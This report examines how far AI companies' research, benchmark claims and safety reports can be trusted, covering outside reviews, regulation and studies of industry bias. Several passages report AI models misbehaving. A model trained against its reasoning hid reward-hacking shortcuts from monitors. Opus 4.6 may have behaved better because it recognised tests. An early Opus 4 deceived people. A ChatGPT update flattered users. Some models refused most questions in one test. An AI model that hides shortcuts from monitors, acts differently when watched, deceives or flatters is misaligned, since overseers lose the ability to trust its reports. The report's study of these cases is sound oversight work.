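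None of these studies can show how often the original results were wrong. An outsider may fail to reproduce a correct result because the paper omits a setting that its authors considered obvious, and rerunning faulty code will produce the same mistaken result every time. Škrinjar and colleagues learned more by running AlphaFold 3 on new examples than they would have by repeating DeepMind's test.

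### Closed models, expensive experiments and company reports

Sharing code does little good if the experiment depends on a model that only its developer can run. A researcher who studies a chatbot can publish every question and every line of code, but the company may change the model the following month. When researchers at Stanford and Berkeley tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, its accuracy was 84% in March 2023 and 51% in June. Anybody who repeated the experiment in June might have thought the March result was an error.

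Companies also withdraw models that researchers have used. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model used in roughly 100 research papers. After complaints, it kept the model available to researchers through a special programme. Developers now often offer dated versions of a model, which stay the same until the developer retires them. The NeurIPS checklist allows restricted access to closed models if other researchers have some way to verify the result, but the conference cannot make a company keep an old model running. Downloadable weights are a better safeguard. Škrinjar and colleagues could test the 2024 version of AlphaFold 3 long after its release because DeepMind had given out a copy.

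Even complete code may not be enough to reproduce the largest experiments. Wohlwend and colleagues lacked the resources to test each of their changes to AlphaFold 3's design on a full-sized model, so they used smaller ones and expected the results to carry over. Gundersen and colleagues had to set aside 8 of the 30 studies they set out to reproduce because they could not get the data or equipment. If training a model costs millions, anyone is unlikely to repeat it to check a paper. A developer can still release the trained model and its individual answers, which lets outsiders check what the model does, but not whether a particular training method made it better.

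Journals and conferences have no say over results that a company publishes itself. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score without submitting a paper. Isomorphic did much the same in February 2026, when it published its own 27-page report on IsoDDE, a drug-design system that succeeds AlphaFold 3. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Isomorphic claimed that IsoDDE was better than the open system Boltz-2 at predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins. It also reported good results for molecules very different from the training data, where Škrinjar and colleagues had found AlphaFold 3 weak. The company released neither the system nor enough detail for others to build it, and its president said it had no plans to reveal how IsoDDE worked.

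*Nature*'s leniency in 2024 therefore did not persuade the company to publish its next system, IsoDDE, in a journal. It did give other scientists a description from which they could build Chai-1 and Boltz-1, but they have nothing comparable for IsoDDE. AlQuraishi, who had criticised the journal's double standard, called IsoDDE a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details". Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz's developers, doubts that secret data explain its performance and treats the reported results as a target to beat. Without access to the system, rivals can only compare their own scores with those Isomorphic chose to report.

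## Outside review of companies' safety reports

No referee had checked Isomorphic's report on IsoDDE, and AI developers also publish most of their safety evidence without peer review. The company that built a model chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results in a system card. Its staff know the model best and can start testing before outsiders have access, so it makes sense for them to do much of the work. But they work for a company that wants to release the model, and they usually know the launch date.

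### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, while advertising that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed the promises this seemed to break. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public model more powerful than those that existed then. It accepted a similar G7 code that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it also promised to explain how outsiders were involved in its testing. Google responded that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming".

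Google published a six-page card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, about three weeks after launching the model. In it, the company described the training data as "a large-scale, diverse collection of data" and listed broad types such as web documents, code and video. Readers could not tell from this whether the data included benchmark questions. A longer report followed in late June.

Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The lawmakers also complained that the card lacked real detail on outside tests, and that Google would not say whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, and that the institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

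This reply, five months after the launch, settled whether the institute had tested the model, but not whether the card was late. Google treated the March release as a preview and had planned to publish its full report with the final version. The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Their definition is better, because a preview can do as much harm as a finished product if as many people use it. PauseAI, which published the letter, campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models and so had a reason to make the lapse look serious, but Google did not dispute the dates.

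Other developers also interpreted their pledges loosely. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", although it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than an earlier model, according to Fortune. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. Each company decided for itself which models the pledges covered, and nobody could overrule it.

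Google has since become much more forthcoming. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages and has separate sections on outside tests on chemical and biological weapons, hacking and manipulation. The value of such tests depends on the terms under which the testers work.

### Three kinds of outside check

Government institutes, independent groups such as METR, and rival developers have all tested models or reviewed companies' evidence. The table gives one example of each.

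| | Government institutes | METR | A rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | British and American tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models, 2025 |
| Access | The model, before release | The report, non-public evidence and answers to questions | Models already on sale, with some outer safeguards switched off |
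| Time | A limited period before the launch | About seven weeks, after the launch | Part of early summer |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Donors, while companies give free use of their models | Apparently each company, for its own tests |
| Who can edit or block publication | The agreements are not public | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it, but did neither | The agreement is not public. Each company wrote its own account. |
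| Unwelcome finding | Known techniques usually got past the model's built-in safeguards | The evidence did not support the report's conclusion | Two OpenAI models were too willing to help with misuse |

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under voluntary agreements. They can call on government experts in weapons and hacking whom a private reviewer could not hire. But they cannot stop a release, and they decide how much to publish. In May 2024 the British institute reported results for five models that showed weak safeguards across the industry, but it identified the models only by colour code names, so readers could not tell which company's safeguards were weakest.

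Both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. Anthropic mentioned the tests in its announcement and said that its existing safety standard was still appropriate. Four weeks later the institutes published their report, in which the American testers wrote that publicly known techniques had defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. This did not directly contradict Anthropic, since other companies' models had the same weakness and Anthropic had not called its safeguards unbreakable. But customers who read only the announcement would not have learned what the two governments' tests had found.

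A government can also want a particular result. In September 2025 the American institute concluded that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The US commerce secretary, whose department runs the institute, presented this as proof of American dominance. The measurements may well be right, but an institute can be financially independent of developers and still depend on government funding.

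### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the clearest account of the terms of an outside review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished on 27 April. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic could also veto the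 whole review. METR wants to end such vetoes, but this one was weakened because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have asked why if it had never appeared.

The main disagreement concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied on it because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's tests of independent work that those tests could no longer set an upper limit on its ability. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would both have chosen that answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

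Five employees had at first given higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR, which saw only summaries of these conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But contacting only people with worrying answers can bias a survey even if everybody is honest. Suppose two of the 16 choose "likely" by mistake, and two others choose "unlikely" by mistake. The survey still shows the correct total of two people who think it likely. If the company then checks only the "likely" answers, it corrects the first two mistakes but not the others, and the survey wrongly shows that nobody thinks it likely.

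Anthropic had also written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR said Anthropic should have reported 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it published one review of the original report and another of the expected revision, and told readers to rely on the review of the original. Publishing both was a good solution, because when a company fixes an error during a review, it can otherwise look as though the reviewers found nothing.

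METR (2026) concluded that the evidence was inadequate but that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based its agreement on its own tests and on the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR (2026) had reasoned similarly in March about whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This reasoning is sensible, but a reviewer cannot use it before a launch. To advise on whether to release the model, METR would have needed much more evidence from Anthropic.

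Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR judged all five redactions in the public version reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one. Its main objection was that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR dropped or softened other objections after private correspondence. For example, Anthropic told METR that its scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of tasks, but that staff had then done a basic check of those. Readers cannot see that correspondence, so they have to trust METR, though that is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

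Anthropic has taken METR's criticism fairly well. The first review, METR (2025), covered a pilot report about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it largely agreed with the reviewers, though it did not accept every concern and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements.

### A review of four companies at once

In February and March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and whether those agents could start running without permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could not veto the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and received a courtesy draft only a week before publication.

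The companies still kept a good deal of control. Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without the public knowing. It could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It says needing good relations with the companies affected these decisions.

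Letting companies leave a review silently can distort the published record in the same way as selective reporting. Suppose six companies join a review and the two with the worst results leave before it ends. The public then reads a fair report on the other four and concludes that the industry is safer than it is. Nobody has suggested that this happened here, but readers could not tell if it had. A reviewer could prevent this by naming the participants at the start.

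Short visits can also limit outside review. When METR investigated the behaviour of some OpenAI agents later in 2026, OpenAI at first planned for METR to spend two days on its premises. It then invited METR back twice, partly because the data in earlier versions of the investigation had been too limited.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Each company used its own tests and accessed the models through the other's public API, with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved as its own models, but said that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often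 but made more mistakes.

Competitors are well qualified to do outside reviews, since they have the staff, computing power and difficult tests. They also have an obvious reason to look for faults. But each company had developed its tests on its own models, which may have made comparisons unfair. Companies that test each other's models also have a reason to soften their criticism. DeepMind was reportedly reluctant to publish on ChatGPT's weaknesses for fear of starting a tit-for-tat.

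A company that reviews a rival's models can also lose access to them. Around the time of the exchange, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and stopped it from using Claude for general purposes, but said it would still allow safety tests. The models in the exchange were already on sale, so neither company could have delayed a launch because of what the other found.

### Bad news that companies published themselves

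Developers sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. In October 2026 Google reported that it had accidentally penalised a model during a training run for what the model wrote in its reasoning, the notes it makes while working on a problem. The penalty was for taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) gives the report's figures. Words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had apparently risen by a quarter. In a comparable run without the mistake, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before.

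Google lost little by publishing this finding. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, so no customer had to worry about the model they were using. The finding also supported Google's policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) used it to explain that policy. It is still valuable, because other developers can make the same mistake and nobody outside Google could have discovered this one.

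Anthropic's similar mistake was more embarrassing because it affected an important model. The company accidentally trained Claude Mythos Preview against the model's own written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. That figure must have come from Anthropic, since only the company could have counted the episodes. After the disclosure, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised the company. The criticism was fair, since this was at least the second such incident. But a developer that made the same error and kept quiet would have avoided criticism, so companies have a reason not to disclose such errors unless all of them have to.

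In other cases the company had already fixed the problem, or the public already knew about it. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised against releasing an early version even inside the company, because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic could also report that the final version behaved better. In the same month OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It admitted that before the launch some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it had gone ahead because other tests and a trial with users looked good. Thousands of users had already seen the flattery by then, but only OpenAI could have told them about the testers' doubts.

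These disclosures are good evidence that internal review does not remove all bad news, but weak evidence of how much it removes, because most of them concerned a small experiment, an early version or a fault that everybody had noticed. Mythos Preview is the main exception. Reporting an unfixed fault in a model about to go on sale would be a harder test of a company's candour.

### Proposed standards for reports and audits

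STREAM is a checklist for the tests that developers describe in system cards. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies. It first covered tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to explain what danger a test is meant to detect, how they built and marked the test, how they ran the model, how the model and people scored, and how the result affected their decisions.

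Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly answered 60% of a set of difficult questions about viruses. This is alarming if professional virologists score 40%, and much less so if they score 90%. Readers also need to know whether the developer tested a version that refuses dangerous questions, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model could have answered correctly. And if the developer did not decide beforehand what score would be too high, it can call almost any score acceptable.

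A developer could follow the STREAM checklist perfectly and still publish a clear account of a badly chosen test. The checklist also depends on the developer telling the truth. It would have exposed some of the gaps in Google's six-page card, but no checklist would have revealed that one of 16 Anthropic employees had not answered a question. METR learned this because Anthropic showed it information that was not in the report.

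The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants auditors to have that kind of access routinely. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI partly over its limits on publishing, launched the institute in January 2026. It develops standards for auditors but does not audit companies itself. Brundage and his co-authors proposed four levels of assurance. At the first level, which resembles the best current practice, auditors have limited time and access. At the fourth, the checks would be strong enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty. They recommend the second level as an early goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors would examine the company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making, as well as its models.

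The comparison with financial auditing is useful but not entirely reassuring, because companies choose and pay their auditors, and some auditors have overlooked fraud to keep a client. AVERI has accepted donations from current and former employees of AI companies, though not from executives, whereas METR refuses money from current employees. No developer has to accept STREAM or AVERI's levels. Brundage hopes that insurers, investors and large customers will insist on audits, which could work if enough of them do.

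### What the law requires

Laws have begun to replace the voluntary pledges that Google and others interpreted for themselves. The table shows the status of each set of rules in early December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Who can enforce them | Largest penalty | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges of 2023 and 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's attorney general. Employees can sue over retaliation. | $1 million per violation | No lawsuit known |
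| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | The state's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet possible |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine known |

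California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The report must say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but a company can comply by saying that none were. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to reduce opposition, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly.

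Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is set out in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). Anthropic's sentence about its survey was inaccurate and concerned a catastrophic risk, but it would probably not break this rule, because one missing answer out of 16 hardly changed the result and the company could plausibly call it an honest mistake.

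SB 53's rule does not cover most of the conduct described in earlier sections. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Meta's advertised ranking for Llama 4 and Google's comparison of chip layouts had nothing to do with such risks. Ordinary advertising laws might apply to some cases of that kind.

Its protection for whistleblowers is similarly narrow. It covers "employees responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing critical safety incidents", according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They may report serious dangers or violations of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Winshell's *California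 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticised late amendments that reduced the number of people who qualify. Employees who face retaliation can sue, but can win only a court order and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

California's SB 53 forbids rules that stop covered employees from reporting serious dangers. It would not help an OpenAI economist who thought the company was hiding job losses, or a Google engineer who suspected an unfair baseline. Satrajit Chatterjee had to rely on an older and more general California law. SB 53 also would not cancel a lifetime promise never to criticise a company, like the one in some DeepMind contracts, if the criticism concerned a misleading benchmark.

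In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first known complaint under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. It is harder to show that a company has broken a vague framework, so the law could encourage vagueness unless the state insists on detail.

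*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) names the level of detail as one of the main choices California still faces. The state's law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials the means to check what the companies claim. Some of the people who worked on the analysis have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, so even experts on outside review are not always fully independent.

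A fine of $1 million is also small for these companies. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. A lawsuit could still hurt a developer by forcing it to hand over internal documents or by alarming customers and investors.

California's AI safety law did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI, a gap that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed legislation on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The attorney general has since backed a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). The public should learn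 more about how the law is working from annual state reports, which start in January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where SB 53 normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with a similar one passed in Illinois.

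The European code of practice goes furthest on outside review. Its signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models for each major risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests. Signatories also promise to give some outside researchers free access after a model's release, and not to take legal action against them for publishing their findings if they follow rules on safe testing and disclosure. This puts outside reviewers in a much better position than METR was in early 2026, when Anthropic could veto its review.

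The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show its compliance in some other way. Fines can reach 3% of turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. Signatories send their full safety reports to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. European officials may therefore learn that an outside evaluator disagreed with a developer without the developer's customers finding out.

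## How typical the cases are: studies of many papers

Outsiders learned of the earlier cases because an employee complained, a competitor checked a result or the company admitted the problem. Such cases are unlikely to be typical, so they cannot show how often companies distort research. To measure that, researchers have to examine a large number of papers, including unremarkable ones, and count how many are distorted.

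Medical researchers have measured whether companies' drug trials reach more favourable results than other trials. Studies of AI papers mostly count things that are easier to measure, such as who wrote the papers and what they were about.

### Drug and device trials

The main evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. The review combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by the makers of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

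| Company-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harm favoured the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding (patients and doctors did not know who got the drug) | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |

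A risk ratio of 1.27 means that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have results that favoured the product. If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 company studies would too. With a ratio of 1.34 for conclusions, the same 60 would compare with about 80. The difference is substantial, but most of the companies' favourable results would have been favourable anyway. The estimate for harm is too imprecise to be of much use, because the true ratio could be well below 1 or nearly 3.

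Company studies' conclusions matched their results less often than other studies' did, although only six papers measured this. A conclusion that goes beyond the results is spin. A company might get better results honestly by paying for trials of only its most promising drugs, but that would not explain the mismatch, because a better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions.

The usual flaws don't explain the difference either. Cochrane found that company trials were no worse than others at assigning patients to treatments, keeping track of them or reporting the planned outcomes, and they had better blinding. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship brings a bias that standard assessments miss. One possible source is the choice of a weak comparison treatment, similar to a badly tuned baseline in chip design.

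A newer review suggests that a funder's control over a study matters more than its money. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) used 2,725 trials from 264 meta-analyses. A meta-analysis pools trials of the same question, so differences between drugs should matter less here. Commercial funding alone made no clear difference to the estimated benefit, but trials at high risk of funder influence exaggerated it by 12% on average, with a margin of 3% to 21%. If an independent trial found that a drug cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%, an exaggeration of this size would make the cut look like 30%.

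Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, but they want others to confirm the result because it differs from earlier findings. If the result is correct, it is a concern for company AI labs, where the company controls the whole study, as in the high-risk trials.

Highly cited clinical trials show a similar pattern. Siena and colleagues (2023) report in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* that the result favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) paid for by companies alone, and in 85 of 106 (80%) where companies shared the cost. Public funders may prefer to join trials with less certain outcomes, so company control may not explain the whole gap.

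Company money doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found larger benefits in the independent studies. Perhaps this is because companies want accurate results when deciding whether to pay for human trials. Yet 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, a difference that could just about be due to chance. An AI developer also needs accurate measurements to decide which model to release, but may still describe them generously in public.

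### What unpublished results do to an average

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that a company can mislead readers by publishing the studies in which a harm, by luck, did not show up. The calculation below shows roughly how large the effect could be.

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical medical chatbot tests it in 100 hospitals to see whether it helps patients keep to their treatment, and it actually has no effect. About half the hospitals' estimates will be above zero. If each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the positive estimates will average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors, which is 4 points. A company that publishes only those 50 or so studies will seem to have shown a benefit of 4 points.

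If the true effect is θ standard errors, the published average is

θ + φ(θ) / Φ(θ)

Here φ(θ) is the height of the bell curve at θ, and Φ(θ) is the share of studies that come out positive.

| True effect of the chatbot | Share of studies published | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 16% | +2.6 points |
| 0 | 50% | +4.0 points |
| +5 points | 84% | +6.4 points |
| +10 points | 98% | +10.3 points |

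This inflates the apparent benefit of the worst products most. It makes a harmful chatbot appear helpful, but barely exaggerates the benefit of a chatbot that helps a lot.

Running more studies doesn't solve the problem. The average of 50 selected studies has a margin of error of less than one point, so readers would feel almost certain of a benefit that does not exist. More studies don't inflate the average further, though, whereas the gain from choosing the best of Meta's chatbot variants grew with the number tested. Publishing half of the negative studies as well would lower the average from 4 points to 1.3.

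In medicine, journals and regulators require researchers to register most trials before they begin, so a reviewer can look for trials whose results were never published. AI developers have no comparable register of experiments.

### Ties between social media researchers and companies

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, by Bak-Coleman and his colleagues, covers 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written papers with their employees. They counted only ties within the journal's disclosure period, which was the past three to five years.

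They found such a tie for 49% of the articles. A reader who checked the authors' employers, the competing-interest statement and the acknowledgements could have found one in only 20% of them. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The 49% counts every article with at least one author who had a tie, but only about a fifth of authors had one. If every article had three authors and ties were spread at random, that would be enough for 49% of articles (1 − 0.8³) to have at least one author with a tie. The most common tie was an earlier paper with a company employee, which may have been about an unrelated subject. However, the researchers must have missed many ties. When they checked editors' CVs, public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

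Editors' ties to companies are a separate worry, because editors choose the referees and decide what to publish. Of 80 academic editors, 34% had a tie to one of the four companies. Editors with recent ties handled 35% of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles disclosed the ties. In 11% of the articles these editors handled, one or more authors had recently co-written a paper with the editor. The researchers found no such case among independent editors.

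About 30% of the 82 referees the journals named also had ties. The researchers estimate from this that only one article in five had no authors, editors or referees with ties. That estimate is less certain than the others, since referees who agree to be named may differ from those who stay anonymous.

The study measures ties and topics. The researchers did not check whether results were wrong, or whether articles with ties were more favourable to the companies. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer to support research on users' behaviour, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether companies changed what people studied or supported people who were already studying it. They also disclosed ties of their own, including one researcher's part in a $50,000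 Meta grant in 2018.

### Who writes AI papers, and about what

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked for company names among the authors' employers in 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. They found at least one in 27.65%. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, reached 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was highest at EMNLP, a leading conference, and lowest at workshops. Most of the papers with company authors were joint work with universities, and fewer than 3% of all papers had only company authors.

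Bosten and Kleinberg count each of these papers as having a conflict of interest, but stress that researchers with a conflict don't necessarily act on it. A Google employee's paper on Finnish grammar would count the same as one comparing Gemini with its rivals. Their method also leaves out grants and past jobs. In the social media study, only 8% of articles had a company employee among the authors, but 49% had some kind of tie. The true share of language papers with a tie may therefore be much higher than 28%. The field's main association does not require authors to declare conflicts at its conferences, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form.

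Who wrote a paper matters less if companies study the same questions as everyone else. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, tested whether they do, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words connected with the risks of AI in everyday use, and found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The rates in the table are calculated from their counts, which divide joint papers between institutions.

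| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and cheating on tasks | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but their figures support a narrower claim, that companies' choice of subjects is somewhat tilted, as it may have been among OpenAI's economists. Universities neglected most of these risks too, though they wrote about medicine, misinformation and finance roughly two to three times as often as companies did. On the other five subjects together, companies were slightly ahead, mainly because they wrote more about false statements and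 coding errors, which also make a product harder to sell. Companies also devoted more of their papers to safety and reliability in general (16%, against 12% at universities). The count leaves out system cards, where developers publish many of their tests for persuasion and similar risks.

The same study found that DeepMind's output of public papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. This is consistent with its scientists' complaints about stricter review, but the output could also have fallen because DeepMind moved many of its researchers to work on Gemini.

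John Ioannidis, who studies research methods at Stanford University, and his colleagues looked at companies that publish nothing. They posted their results in July 2026, and Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* quotes an article in *Science* about the results. The team identified 317 private AI companies that had been valued at more than $1 billion, then searched for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, since those positions usually go to the people who did or led most of the work.

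More than half of the companies had none. Together, the 317 companies had 2,077 and accounted for about one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the group's citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their results, as Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face told *Science*. It also excludes Google and Meta, because they are not private companies. Some start-ups may publish little because they have no findings to report, such as one that builds a sales tool on somebody else's model. Nur Ahmed, who studies the AI industry at the University of Arkansas, said that AI companies have learned that they often gain little from disclosing their discoveries, whereas drug companies can publish theirs and still protect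 them with patents. The low numbers are good evidence that referees see little of these companies' work, but not that the companies are hiding bad results.

### Company scores against independent ones

Repeating a company's measurement is a more direct check on its honesty. Epoch AI did this for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

| Model | Company's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
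|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
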